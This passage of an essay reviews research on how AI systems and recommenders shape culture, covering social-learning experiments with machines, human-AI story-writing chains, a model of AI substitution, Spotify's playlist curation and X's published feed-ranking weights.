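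In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines were gone, but in the other six it died out. In each later generation of the mixed populations, 30 to 50 per cent of people described the strategy in writing, which means that many of them had understood it and were not just repeating moves.

Several things had changed since 2022, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. There were now three machines, they played much better than people, and learners practised on four networks with a demonstrator's help. Learners also chose among five demonstrators after seeing their average scores, and 87 per cent chose the highest scorer. In the researchers' simulations, good strategies disappeared when agents could not tell who was doing well or when a strategy was too hard to pass on. In pilot tests, people found the easier strategies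 without help and could not learn the harder ones, so the range of suitable strategies was narrow.

These learners kept a good deal of control, since they chose their own teachers and many could explain what they had learned. Yet by the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned through a line of teachers that began with a machine. This is progress when one strategy is best, but the same pattern in music would mean a severe loss of variety.

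The two kinds of task also score options differently. A route through the network earned the same points however many people used it, so copying the top scorer spreads good routes. A song's score in Music Lab was its download count, which partly reflected the influence of earlier counts on people's choices, so choosing the most downloaded songs magnifies early luck.

Go, which also has clear winners, offers a check outside the laboratory. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study of four centuries of recorded games, which found that superhuman AI changed opening moves only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before such programs existed.

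### A recommender that is never wrong

An operator might try to avoid these problems with a recommender that measures real worth instead of popularity. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) simulates a perfect one. Its 100 simulated people, or agents, acquire cultural traits that build on one another, as algebra builds on arithmetic. Each agent has a limited amount of effort. Trying to invent a trait takes 10 units and often fails, copying the most successful neighbour takes 5, and accepting a recommendation takes 1. The recommender has data on every trait in the population, including its exact value, and offers each agent the most valuable one that the agent is ready to learn.

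Populations did best when agents learned partly from the recommender and partly from their neighbours. The best share of recommendations was about 70 per cent when each agent had only one neighbour on average, and lower when agents had more. Relying entirely on the recommender was never best, and a mix was still best when recommendations carried the same penalty as copying.

With more recommendations, agents always reached more advanced traits, but beyond a certain point the total value of their traits fell. This is probably because agents who can nearly always copy seldom invent, which leaves fewer traits to choose from. Czaplicka and colleagues give this explanation for populations in which everyone has many neighbours.

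This weakens the case for complete delegation, even to a system with the right objective and perfect information. But the simulation contains no data on human behaviour, and it assumes that a trait has the same value for everyone, which is not true of the songs a recommender selects.

### Stories passed between people and language models

Researchers have also run experiments on creative work, which has no correct answer. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed 879 people and copies of the language model GPT-4o in grids of 25 positions. Over 25 rounds, each participant chose a story from a neighbour and rewrote it. Every grid began with the same short story about a man named John, whose cat was playing with his missing key.

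Human raters gave the stories from all-AI grids the highest marks for creativity, 3.57 out of 5, against 2.48 for all-human grids and 2.33 for mixed ones. The AI stories began as the most varied, but they became more alike over time and kept returning to space. People tended to keep John and his key in their stories. Stories from the mixed grids became steadily more varied and ended up the most varied of the three. Each participant both chose and rewrote a story, so the results do not separate the effects of machine selection from those of machine writing.

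Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided writing into planning, drafting, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. In all, 333 people contributed to 427 versions of stories. All-AI chains again received higher creativity ratings than all-human chains, 5.10 against 4.35 out of 7. But this time their stories were much more alike, with an average diversity of 0.19 against 0.53, where 0 would mean that all the stories for a given prompt had the same meaning.

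The two experiments differ in two ways that could explain their conflicting results. Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone a finished story, which people stayed close to, and measured differences in wording. Li and colleagues gave only a prompt and measured differences in meaning. Anyone who claims that AI makes culture more uniform therefore needs to specify what people were given to start with and what the researchers measured.

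Li and colleagues also tested which single human role makes the most difference in a chain that is otherwise all AI. Final diversity was 0.40 when people did the revising, 0.36 when they planned the story, and 0.28 when they wrote the first draft. When people only reviewed drafts and the AI revised them, it was 0.21, no higher than with no people. Human revision also gave the lowest creativity ratings of the four arrangements, though the differences in ratings could have been due to chance. The result for reviewers is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep people in control by having them comment on a machine's work.

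When people hand only selection over to AI, the loss may be small. In coding chains described by Youngblood and colleagues, AI judges inflated scores and preferred AI work, but replacing a human selector with one of these judges did not worsen the results as long as a human kept writing the instructions. Mixed groups of humans and AI can also do well when a task has a right answer. In a word-guessing task, they outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*).

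### When reliance on AI uses up variety

A few dozen rounds are too few to show how a loss of variety affects a culture in the long run. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) model the long-run effects in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They distinguish people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

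The model starts from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how skills accumulate. Each person tries to copy the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is *z*. Most copies fall short by an amount that depends on *α*, and how much they vary depends on *β*. A few copies turn out better than the original by chance, and the next generation copies those. Under the probability distribution that Zhong and colleagues use, the average copy has a skill of about *z* − *α* + 0.58*β*, and the best of *N* copies has an expected skill of about *z* − *α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.58).

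Using AI reduces both the error and the variation. In one example, using AI as a complement cuts *α* by 20 per cent and *β* by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. The table applies these cuts to a population of 1,000 with arbitrary starting values of *α* = 4 and *β* = 1, and gives each result relative to the person copied.

| Everyone's use of AI | Average copy | Best copy |
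|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| Complement | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Substitute | −1.7 | +1.7 |

Substitute use gives the best average result, but the best copy improves on the original by only about half as much as it does without AI. Because the next generation learns from the best copy, the population advances more slowly. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations with substitute use were ahead at first, but those with complement use overtook them after 18 generations.

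People in the model also copy one another's way of using AI. Each person meets another at random and is more likely to adopt the other's habit if the other is more skilled. In a single mixed population, substitute use takes over completely, because its users do better on average and can still learn from the best performer, whoever that is. The resulting loss of variety slows everyone down, including those who did not cause it.

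Dividing the population into groups can change the outcome. In this version, people copy skills only within their own group and copy habits of AI use mostly within it. A group of complement users has time to become more skilled than the others, and outsiders then adopt its habits for that reason. In one run with three groups, complement use won when 85 per cent of the encounters in which people could copy habits took place within a group. With other settings, across 100 runs, it spread only when that figure was above about 90 per cent. Below that, substitute use spread before the advantage of variety had built up.

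These results rest on strong assumptions:

- Skill has a single scale, and people can tell who ranks highest.
- AI improves the average result and makes results more alike, and substitute use does both more strongly.
- The effects of AI never change, and everyone uses the same system.
- People judge a way of using AI by the skill of its users, without considering its effect on the group.

The second assumption has some support. Youngblood and colleagues report a brainstorming study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas that people developed with ChatGPT, 94 per cent overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The story experiments of Li and colleagues also support the assumption, but those of Shiiku and colleagues fit it less well. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's underlying model lacks strong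 empirical validation. They also left out the possibility that AI speeds up learning so much that culture advances very far before it stalls.

The model contains no recommender, but it suggests one way a recommender could do harm. In the model, boundaries protect variety, and Robin Hanson thinks the modern world has largely lost these boundaries. A recommender that showed people everywhere the same successful examples would weaken them further.

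### Right answers and matters of taste

When a task has a right answer or a score, researchers can tell whether a change is an improvement. Hardy and colleagues could separate bias from accuracy because they knew how many dots were blue. Brinkmann and colleagues could call the machines' strategy better because it earned more points. Without those standards, they could have concluded only that people in networks gave more similar answers, or that players had begun to act like machines.

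Some of the mechanisms probably carry over to taste. People copy what appears successful, and they tend to drop what goes against their inclinations, even if it works. But the experiments cannot show when a change in taste is a loss. Music Lab's nearest equivalent to a right answer was what people downloaded without seeing other people's choices. Researchers can use that standard to show that a ranking moved an audience away from what its members would have chosen separately. But the standard is based on existing taste, so it would have counted against *Acid Trax*, which helped create a taste that few people yet had.

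Later judgements may be a better test. Youngblood and colleagues summarise a study of 130,882 lines of descent on Artbreeder, a site where people make new images by altering existing ones. Users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, but the more novel ones led to more popular results. Even when people do the selecting themselves, they can evidently choose against what they or others will later like.

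Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people may have left some strategies unexplored for good reasons, including ethical ones. In the network task, nobody had such a reason, because a loss of 50 points wronged no one and the score included everything that mattered. The researchers also chose the objective. Players could ignore the machine's strategy, but they could not argue that the game should reward something else. A public that wants control over its culture would need to be able to make that argument, and to change the objective if the argument succeeded.

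## Spotify: music chosen by editors, listeners and software

Spotify combines influences that the experiments mostly studied one at a time. Its editors choose songs for playlists, listeners play some and skip others, and its software uses both to recommend more. The company sets the objective for the whole system, and musicians and listeners have no vote on it.

### How a track finds listeners

For their 2019 article *First Week Is Editorial, Second Week Is Algorithmic*, the sociologists Tiziano Bonini and Alessandro Gandini observed and interviewed people who worked in music curation. In their account, editors usually give a new track its first audience by putting it on a playlist. The resulting plays, skips and saves then determine how much further the software spreads the track. Editors consult the same kind of data when they choose tracks, so Bonini and Gandini call the combined power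 "algo-torial".

A good place on a playlist is worth a great deal. Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026), in *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content*, a report for the European Commission, surveyed more than 400 people about how they find music and books. Only 15 per cent did not use playlists, and the top position on one could bring a track about 14 million extra plays, according to Side-Line's *Is Europe's music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?*

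Spotify also influences which playlists people find, because it controls its search page. Max Pachali and Hannes Datta of Tilburg University followed 34,483 professionally curated playlists from October 2019 to March 2020. A place on the search page raised a playlist's follower count by about 1 per cent, while adding a major-label superstar raised it by about 0.5 per cent, according to INFORMS's *How Spotify Shapes Your Music Listening Habits with Playlists* (2025).

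Labels and artists can also accept a lower royalty to have Spotify recommend a track more often. Under Discovery Mode, which Spotify announced in November 2020, the label chooses which tracks to promote and pays no fee in advance, but the lower rate applies to the plays that result. If the royalty fell by 30 per cent, for example, those plays would have to rise by more than 43 per cent for the label to earn more. But tracks compete for recommendations, so if every label promotes its tracks, most will be recommended about as often as before and earn less per play. Clarke and colleagues list practices that link visibility to reduced royalties among their concerns about fairness.

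Listeners have gained new ways to ask for what they want. In February 2023 Spotify released the AI DJ, which plays a stream of songs with spoken commentary and lets listeners tell it what they like. In January 2026 the company added Prompted Playlists. *Convenient personalization or death of organic discovery?* (Semancik, 2026) describes how the software builds a playlist from a listener's written request, their listening history and what is currently happening in music. This gives listeners more personal control than autoplay did, and some social media feeds now accept similar instructions. But a request for one playlist does very little to change what other people hear.

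### The case for shared control of culture

In *Is Spotify Bad for Democracy?* (2022), the legal philosopher Gingerich is mainly concerned with what other people hear. He defends cultural democracy, meaning shared control over the values and forms of life that circulate in a society. Elections and laws determine only part of how people live. Much of the rest depends on songs, jokes, stories and ideas about what makes life worthwhile, and he thinks everyone should have a roughly equal chance to influence these too.

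He gives two reasons. Citizens who regard one another as equals should take each other seriously as contributors to culture as well as to politics. And a people that governs itself should not have its way of life fixed by a foreign power, by an elite or by its own past. To show why open institutions are not enough, he imagines a community in which everyone learns to write songs and publishers consider proposals from anyone, but people listen only to the music they have known for decades. Occasionally somebody writes a strange new melody, and nearly everyone avoids it or rejects it without considering it. The composer has almost no chance of changing the culture, even though nobody has censored the work.

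Gingerich concludes that cultural democracy also requires people to attend to cultural works for the works' own sake, without following a habit or someone else's script. The works also need to express different ideas of what is good. His example comes from the critic Elaine Scarry, who had decided that palm trees were ugly, then stood on a balcony with a palm's leaves at eye level and found them beautiful. If she had been able to filter palm trees out of her life, she would never have discovered her mistake.

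He argues that Spotify works as such a filter. It makes money by keeping people on the service, so it recommends songs they will like immediately, which tend to resemble songs they already like. It has little reason to offer music they wish they liked, or music that might annoy them for a month before they came to like it. A friend might suggest such a record because the friend can see how a person's present taste could lead to it. Friends also differ and have limited memories, so their suggestions vary. The big streaming services have similar catalogues and data, and the same commercial aim.

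The premise about money is oversimplified. In a footnote, Gingerich acknowledges that most of Spotify's revenue comes from subscriptions, which may give the company less reason to maximise time spent listening. Spotify loses revenue when a bored subscriber cancels, even after a year of completed plays.

### Spot and the bagpipes

To show how a minority taste can disappear, Gingerich invents a user called Spot. On a typical morning, West Coast hip hop accounts for 0.2 of Spot's preferences, country and dance music for 0.15 each, Baroque music for 0.05, and Celtic bagpipes for 0.000999. The remainder goes to genres Spot likes even less. Spot looks through at most 500 songs between 9 a.m. and noon.

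The example adapts a model of television channels that compete for viewers. Songs in the same genre split Spot's preference for that genre, so with *n* hip hop songs on offer, each is worth 0.2/*n*. Even the 200th hip hop song is worth 0.001, slightly more than the first bagpipe song. The same is true of the 150th country song, the 150th dance track and the 50th Baroque piece. Those 550 songs all come before the first bagpipe song, which Spot never reaches because Spot never gets past 500.

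The software has measured Spot's taste correctly but still eliminates part of it because of the selection rule, which personalised recommendation does not require. If the software picked songs in proportion to Spot's preferences, a bagpipe tune would turn up about every second morning. The rule also serves Spot badly overall, because about 45 per cent of Spot's taste lies in genres even smaller than bagpipes, and none of them gets a song. A company that wanted Spot to renew a subscription might well choose another rule, so the example shows a risk of narrow systems but does not show that Spotify has this problem.

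### From one listener to a public

Gingerich argues that the arrangement affects other people, even though Spot may not miss the bagpipes and many people would call it convenient. A piper needs listeners who might change their minds. If millions of listeners become slightly harder to surprise, the piper loses some chance of influencing the culture, whether or not the piper uses Spotify. Gingerich compares this to democracy, which needs more than a handful of citizens to vote.

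This is a good answer to the claim that listening is nobody else's business, but it does not establish that narrow listening makes a narrow culture. Two towns could each have four listeners and the same four genres. In the first town, each listener plays only one genre, and no two listeners choose the same one. In the second, all four listeners divide their time equally among the genres. Every genre gets the same number of plays in both towns, so their charts could be identical. But nobody in the first town hears music that could win them over to a neighbour's taste. Gingerich would count that as a loss, but measures of variety across a whole catalogue would not show it.

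Gingerich also does not say how many open-minded listeners a culture needs. Phuture's *Acid Trax* helped to found a genre without first winning over all of Chicago. If a few thousand curious people can establish a style, then making everyone else slightly less open to new music might delay its spread without preventing it. Gingerich expects small effects to grow over time as software learns from tastes that it has already narrowed. That is plausible, but he does not measure how fast this happens or how much friends, concerts and critics offset it.

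He also thinks that personalised recommendations give people less to discuss than they had when everyone watched the same few television channels. Lee and Johar (2026), in *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement*, tested something close to this in eleven experiments involving platforms such as Spotify and TikTok. When people who identified only weakly with music or short videos perceived content as tailored to them, they enjoyed it more and so were more willing to discuss the subject. Others became less willing. The results are evidence against the idea that personalisation simply isolates people, though the experiments measured people's intention to talk, not how much they went on to talk.

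Gingerich concedes that streaming gives people access to far more music than record shops did, that anyone can avoid recommendations by typing a band's name, and that research on what listeners do is limited. He writes about a hypothetical, improved Spotify and expects it to make culture only "marginally less democratic" than the same technology would under an owner with different aims. Public broadcasters, whose objectives can include a cultural mandate, come closest to providing that comparison. For Spotify itself, researchers have mostly had to compare recommended listening with other listening on the same service.

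### What Spotify's own data showed in 2019

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) made that comparison using Spotify's own records, which predate the AI DJ and Prompted Playlists. The main data cover more than 100 million users and about 70 billion plays from the first 28 days of July 2019.

To measure how broad a person's listening was, they used Spotify's mathematical space of songs. Each song's position in it is a vector, or list of 40 numbers, based on which songs appear together in 850 million playlists. Each listener then received a score:

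*GS* = Σ *w*ⱼ cos(*s*ⱼ, *μ*) / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is the vector of song *j*, *w*ⱼ is the number of times the person played it, and *μ* is the average of the vectors of all the songs they played, weighted by plays. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a lower score means broader listening. Someone who played a single song all month would score 1, while someone who divided their plays equally between two songs with vectors of equal length at right angles would score about 0.71.

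Anderson and colleagues scored how varied each paying subscriber's listening was, with one score for music they had found through searches, their own collections or other users' playlists, and another for music that Spotify had selected. For the vast majority, the music that Spotify selected was less varied. Between July 2018 and July 2019, people whose listening became more varied also shifted away from Spotify's selections and towards their own.

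This fits Gingerich's prediction, but two problems weaken the support. The study counted charts and playlists made by human editors as music selected by Spotify, so it does not isolate the effect of software. People may also use recommendations when they want similar music, perhaps for a run or a dinner, and search for themselves when they want something different. Anderson and colleagues say they could not tell whether recommendations caused narrower listening.

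They also found that, among people who played similar amounts of music, those with broad tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Users of the free service with broad tastes were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers. Devoted music lovers might be more likely both to listen broadly and to subscribe, but if broad listening itself keeps people subscribed, Spotify has a commercial reason to encourage it.

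Short tests might not reveal that reason. In a one-week experiment, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned 540,000 users of the free service to different orderings of playlists built around decades, such as "All Out 80s". Ordering songs by similarity to a user's past listening, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 10 per cent among people with broad tastes and by 26 per cent among people with narrow ones. The experiment did not measure whether a week of familiar songs narrowed anyone's taste.

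Better prediction can also help works that are not already famous. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users. Improved recommendations shifted viewing from a few hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles, and people watched more overall. The paper proposes that a weak recommender suggests popular titles when it has little information about a viewer, while a better one learns more from the same data. Recommenders therefore don't inherently concentrate attention. However, the result describes viewing across the whole catalogue, so each viewer could still have watched a narrower range of titles.

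### Songs from nearby

Musicians outside the largest markets worry more about whether people in their own country will hear them than about the range of music any one listener hears. In a 2025 report for the Australia Institute, Spotify's former chief economist Will Page concluded that streaming algorithms were "killing" Australian music. The number of Australians among the 10,000 artists most streamed in Australia fell by 30 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Page blamed software that took account of language but ignored geography.

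Malik and Morrow (2026), in *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, checked this claim with data from February 2025. They analysed 2.27 million tracks, 12,333 artists and 5,000 editor-made and AI-made Spotify playlists from seven English-speaking countries. They found no evidence that AI was killing Australian music, but found that it made things harder for newer artists. The AI playlists in every country closely resembled the American ones, and they drew on only a quarter as many different tracks as the editors' playlists. The article doesn't say how many playlists of each kind the sample contained, which makes that last figure harder to interpret.

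Fame may explain part of the American advantage. In the sample, established artists made 77 per cent of the American tracks but only 22 per cent of the Australian ones. Software that favoured established artists would therefore favour Americans, even if it had no information about nationality. Malik and Morrow studied a single month, so they cannot show whether this caused the decline Page described.

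Clarke and colleagues found that domestic songs did fairly well in Europe but songs from neighbouring countries did not. European music made up 38 per cent of the songs in top streaming charts, with 24 percentage points coming from domestic artists and 14 from artists from other EU countries.

In the same study, researchers tested recommendations more directly. According to Side-Line, they gave lists of songs to a popular streaming service's official recommendation tool and counted the local songs it returned. When a list contained no local artists, the share of local songs in the recommendations stayed close to zero in every country they analysed. When they added local songs, the share rose, though by different amounts in different countries. In some small countries with the same language as a larger market, it remained well below the share in the list they had supplied.

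This test is the best evidence here for Gingerich's fear that software will tie people to their past. A teenager in Sofia who starts out with American songs would get almost no Bulgarian ones from such a tool, while one who already plays Bulgarian music would get more, though both would get recommendations that suited them. Real services also have editors, charts and social features, so the test shows only what one tool does on its own.

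People may not notice what they are missing. In the European survey, 62 per cent felt that algorithms helped them discover new music. Only 27 per cent agreed that streaming services helped them discover music in other languages, and 42 per cent disagreed. The survey had just over 400 participants across Europe, too few to draw many conclusions about any one country.

Books are a useful comparison because about three-quarters of European book sales still take place in physical bookshops. In the data that Clarke and colleagues examined, EU titles typically made up less than 10 per cent of the most popular books on platforms with a global audience. National authors did much better on local platforms and on the national storefronts of international ones. But books from other EU countries usually had a small share even there, and Clarke and colleagues point to the cost of translation and the low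 price of English editions. A recommender can do little for a novel in a language its users can't read. Some of music's difficulty in crossing borders may likewise come from language and market size, which would remain whatever objective a recommender was given.

EU law requires video platforms to devote 30 per cent of their catalogues to European works and make them prominent. Side-Line notes that no equivalent exists for music or books. Such a rule for music would be a form of collective control, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as local and whether a listener must see it.

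### Editors also favour the famous

If software neglects newcomers, handing selection back to editors may not solve the problem. In *Editorial recommendation and emerging artists' highlighting on Spotify*, Laqueyrerie and M'Barki (2025) followed playlists that Spotify and the major labels curated in France from October 2021 to September 2024. They used two years' seniority to separate emerging artists from established ones. The share of emerging artists fell over the period for every type of curator. Those who were included had lower positions, appeared on less popular playlists and stayed for less time.

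Laqueyrerie and M'Barki also estimated how a track's plays changed after an editor added it to a playlist or removed it. Emerging and established artists gained about the same percentage of plays when added, and lost about the same percentage when removed. Equal percentage gains still widen the gap in plays. If a playlist raised everyone's plays by 20 per cent, an artist with 10,000 plays would gain 2,000, while one with a million would gain 200,000. An editor who treated both artists alike could therefore add far more to the income of the more popular one.

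So popularity bias can arise without automation, just as Music Lab's download counts produced runaway hits without prediction software. The French study did not compare editors with software, so it does not show that they are equally biased. Malik and Morrow did compare them, and found much more variety in the editors' playlists. Both findings can be true, because editors can prefer established artists and still choose from a wider range of them.

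It is also doubtful whether these editors provide an independent human standard. They work for Spotify or the major labels and, as Bonini and Gandini observed, they use the platform's data. John Peel could play a session by Galaxie 500 without seeing how many listeners had skipped the last one. An editor who sees such figures may come to select music by the same objective as the software.

Editors could not choose all the music themselves. In 2023, streaming services offered 184 million tracks, according to Clarke and colleagues, and people had played nearly 80 million of them fewer than ten times. At three minutes a track, one person listening day and night would need about 1,050 years to hear the full catalogue. AI-generated music now makes up nearly a fifth of new uploads. Some software has to select what editors hear, so the practical questions are how to divide the work between editors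 and software and which objective each part should follow.

### Ending a trial before people learn to listen

A new artist usually works in a style that listeners know. A new style is harder to judge because people may need to hear it many times before they enjoy it. The economist Knight uses hip-hop as an example in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (2026). At a party in the Bronx in August 1973, DJ Kool Herc looped the percussion breaks from funk records. Radio stations largely avoided the resulting music for years, and it took two decades to become the best-selling genre in the United States. Knight argues that if a recommender had controlled all music discovery in 1978, it would have recommended some hip-hop to fans of disco and funk, recorded little engagement and stopped recommending it.

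Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a service has one place a week to fill, and that the share of listeners who finish a song depends on how often they have heard its style in that place:

| Times heard | Finish a funk song | Finish a hip-hop song |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 60% | 25% |
| 9 to 26 | 55% | 50% |
| 27 to 52 | 50% | 75% |

In an eight-week trial, the average listener would finish 2.0 songs if the service played hip-hop and 4.8 if it played funk. The software would correctly detect that listeners did not yet like hip-hop, and would drop it. But over a full year, the average listener would finish 30.5 songs with hip-hop and only 27.7 with funk. Hip-hop's total would not pass funk's until week 41, so even a six-month comparison of totals would favor funk. The worst choice would be eight weeks of hip-hop followed by 44 weeks of funk, with 25.7 songs finished, because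 listeners would hear hip-hop while it was unfamiliar and lose it before they came to like it.

Knight calls this error myopia. It can occur even when the software correctly models how familiarity works, if the operator judges the software over too short a period. The other error he describes is treating engagement as a measure of quality while ignoring that earlier recommendations helped to produce it. Funk's decline in the table comes from overplaying, and a rest might reverse it. Software that didn't account for this could keep making accurate predictions about bored listeners without detecting that its own recommendations had caused their boredom.

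His evidence is a mathematical model, which he checked with 1,000 simulated trials (Dolan, 2026, *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*). In the model, moderate prediction errors made listeners better off in the long run because they occasionally introduced unfamiliar styles and gave listeners a rest from their favourites. Too many errors made listeners worse off. The Netflix experiment is consistent with this, because better prediction could spread viewing across more titles now and still prevent people from acquiring tastes that take years to form.

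Engagement may favour familiar music in practice. Josh Antonuccio, a music industry specialist at Ohio University, told Semancik that an early Spotify algorithm was supposed to recommend only new music, but it accidentally included some songs that people already knew, and engagement jumped. A company that judged the algorithm by engagement would have had good reason to keep recommending familiar songs.

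The history of hip-hop supports a slightly different lesson from Knight's. Human gatekeepers also rejected it, and for longer than most software trials last. It survived because people could hear it at parties that no radio programmer controlled. In Knight's thought experiment, the recommender controls all discovery, so there are no such parties. Listeners still have other routes today. In the European survey, 85 per cent found music through friends and family and 73 per cent at concerts, although 89 per cent also found it through streaming. Short trials become more dangerous as those other routes shrink.

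Longer trials would also have drawbacks. A style that listeners would never enjoy could produce the same eight-week result as hip-hop in the table. If they still finished only 25 per cent of its songs after a year, they would have finished 13 songs instead of 27.7. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports experiments with records of film ratings and music listening, in which pushing more novelty on users often brought diminishing, unstable or negative returns. The point at which this happened varied from one recommender to another. Records of past choices cannot show what people would have come to like after a year of something unfamiliar, but the results suggest that simply adding novelty is a poor remedy.

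An operator could instead look for growth. If the same people finish more songs in a style at the twentieth hearing than at the fifth, the style may deserve more time even while its total is low. Knight similarly recommends that platforms track how familiar their own past choices have made each style. Somebody would still have to decide how many unwelcome songs listeners should hear for the sake of tastes they might acquire. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) shows why that decision matters with a model in which a consumer learns her preferences only by trying what a provider chooses to offer. The provider then influences which of her possible tastes she discovers.

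Prompted Playlists let listeners take over part of this decision. Someone who wants to learn to enjoy bagpipes can ask for a gentle introduction and keep asking for a year. This works for tastes a person already knows about and hopes to acquire, but in 1973 nobody could have asked for the music at Kool Herc's party, because it did not have a name yet.

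## X: a feed ranked by predicted engagement

The social media company X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, "For You", whereas outsiders have to infer most of Spotify's rules from what its listeners hear. "For You" mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. The code shows which choices people at X make and which they leave to a model's predictions. Researchers have also tested how switching between this feed and a chronological one affects people's opinions.

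### From thousands of features to one model

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company first released its recommendation code in March 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reproduces a post in which Musk promised that, after the release, any interested person could determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The 2023 system relied heavily on hand-made parts. Its main ranking model took in several thousand features, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). A feature is a piece of information that engineers choose to give a model, such as how often a user has liked an author's earlier posts. Engineers also wrote rules that changed scores directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that one rule multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by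 between two and four. The effect on how many people saw those posts could have been smaller or larger, because it also depended on how users responded.

X published the code of a replacement in January 2026 and updated the release in May. The documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) by Musk's company xAI, states: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Heuristics are rules of thumb, like the boost for subscribers. A single model called Phoenix now works out what is relevant to a user from the posts they have liked, replied to or shared. Its design comes from Grok-1, an early xAI language model, but Phoenix predicts what the user will do rather than writing text or weighing reasons for showing a post.

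### How predictions become an order

For each candidate post, Phoenix estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, block its author, and so on. The system then adds these probabilities together, after multiplying each one by a weight:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*(*action*ᵢ)

Here *P*(*action*ᵢ) is the predicted probability of one action, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that X gives to that action. Unwelcome actions such as blocking have negative weights. The 2023 system also used a weighted sum, so the new model changed how X predicts actions but not how it combines the predictions.

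An example with invented weights shows how much they affect a post's score. If a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50, Post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 − 50 × 0.001 = 0.15. The last column of the table gives the scores if X cuts the reply weight to 5.

| | *P*(like) | *P*(reply) | *P*(block) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
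| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Post B might be an insult to the user's favourite band. The user is less likely to like it than post A, but more likely to reply to it or block its author. With a reply weight of 10, post B ranks first. At 8 the two posts tie, and at 5 post B ranks second, although the predictions stay the same. Even perfectly accurate predictions would not settle which post should come first, because that depends on how much a reply is worth.

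X published its real weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, lists them, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
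| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the chance that one viewer will do something, not the number of people who have already done it. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.02. Some readers divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day.

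### What people at X still decide

People at X choose which actions affect the ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, all about what users do on the service, including how many seconds they will spend on a post. A post that changes how someone thinks about a subject a month later gets no credit unless it also made them pause, tap or type. Phoenix can draw on far more of a user's history than a human editor could, but X's feed is still a narrow system because its objective is a fixed list of reactions.

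People also choose the weights, and giving replies a heavy weight may promote posts that users dislike. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about their values and shared their feeds through a browser extension. The posts from accounts they followed reflected those values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies seemed to be a large part of the reason. They made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disliked, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch.

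Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the explanation. He wrote that predicting replies had contributed most to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. In July 2026 the company had responded by giving extra weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, quadrupling it, and does so only for original posts by people who follow the user back. The ordinary reply weight has also fallen, from 13.5 in the 2023 system to 5.

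This is operator control working fairly well. Staff traced a harm to one term in the formula and changed it with a new hand-made rule. They needed the rule because the formula had counted quarrels and conversations the same way, and predicting replies more accurately would not have distinguished them.

The August code contains several other rules of this kind, which the system applies after the sum:

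- If one author has several posts in the running, the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, down to a minimum of 25 per cent.
- Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score.
- The system can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed.

The third rule gives newcomers a place in the feed that ranking by predicted engagement alone might not. In the French study, Spotify's editors rarely gave emerging musicians this kind of help.

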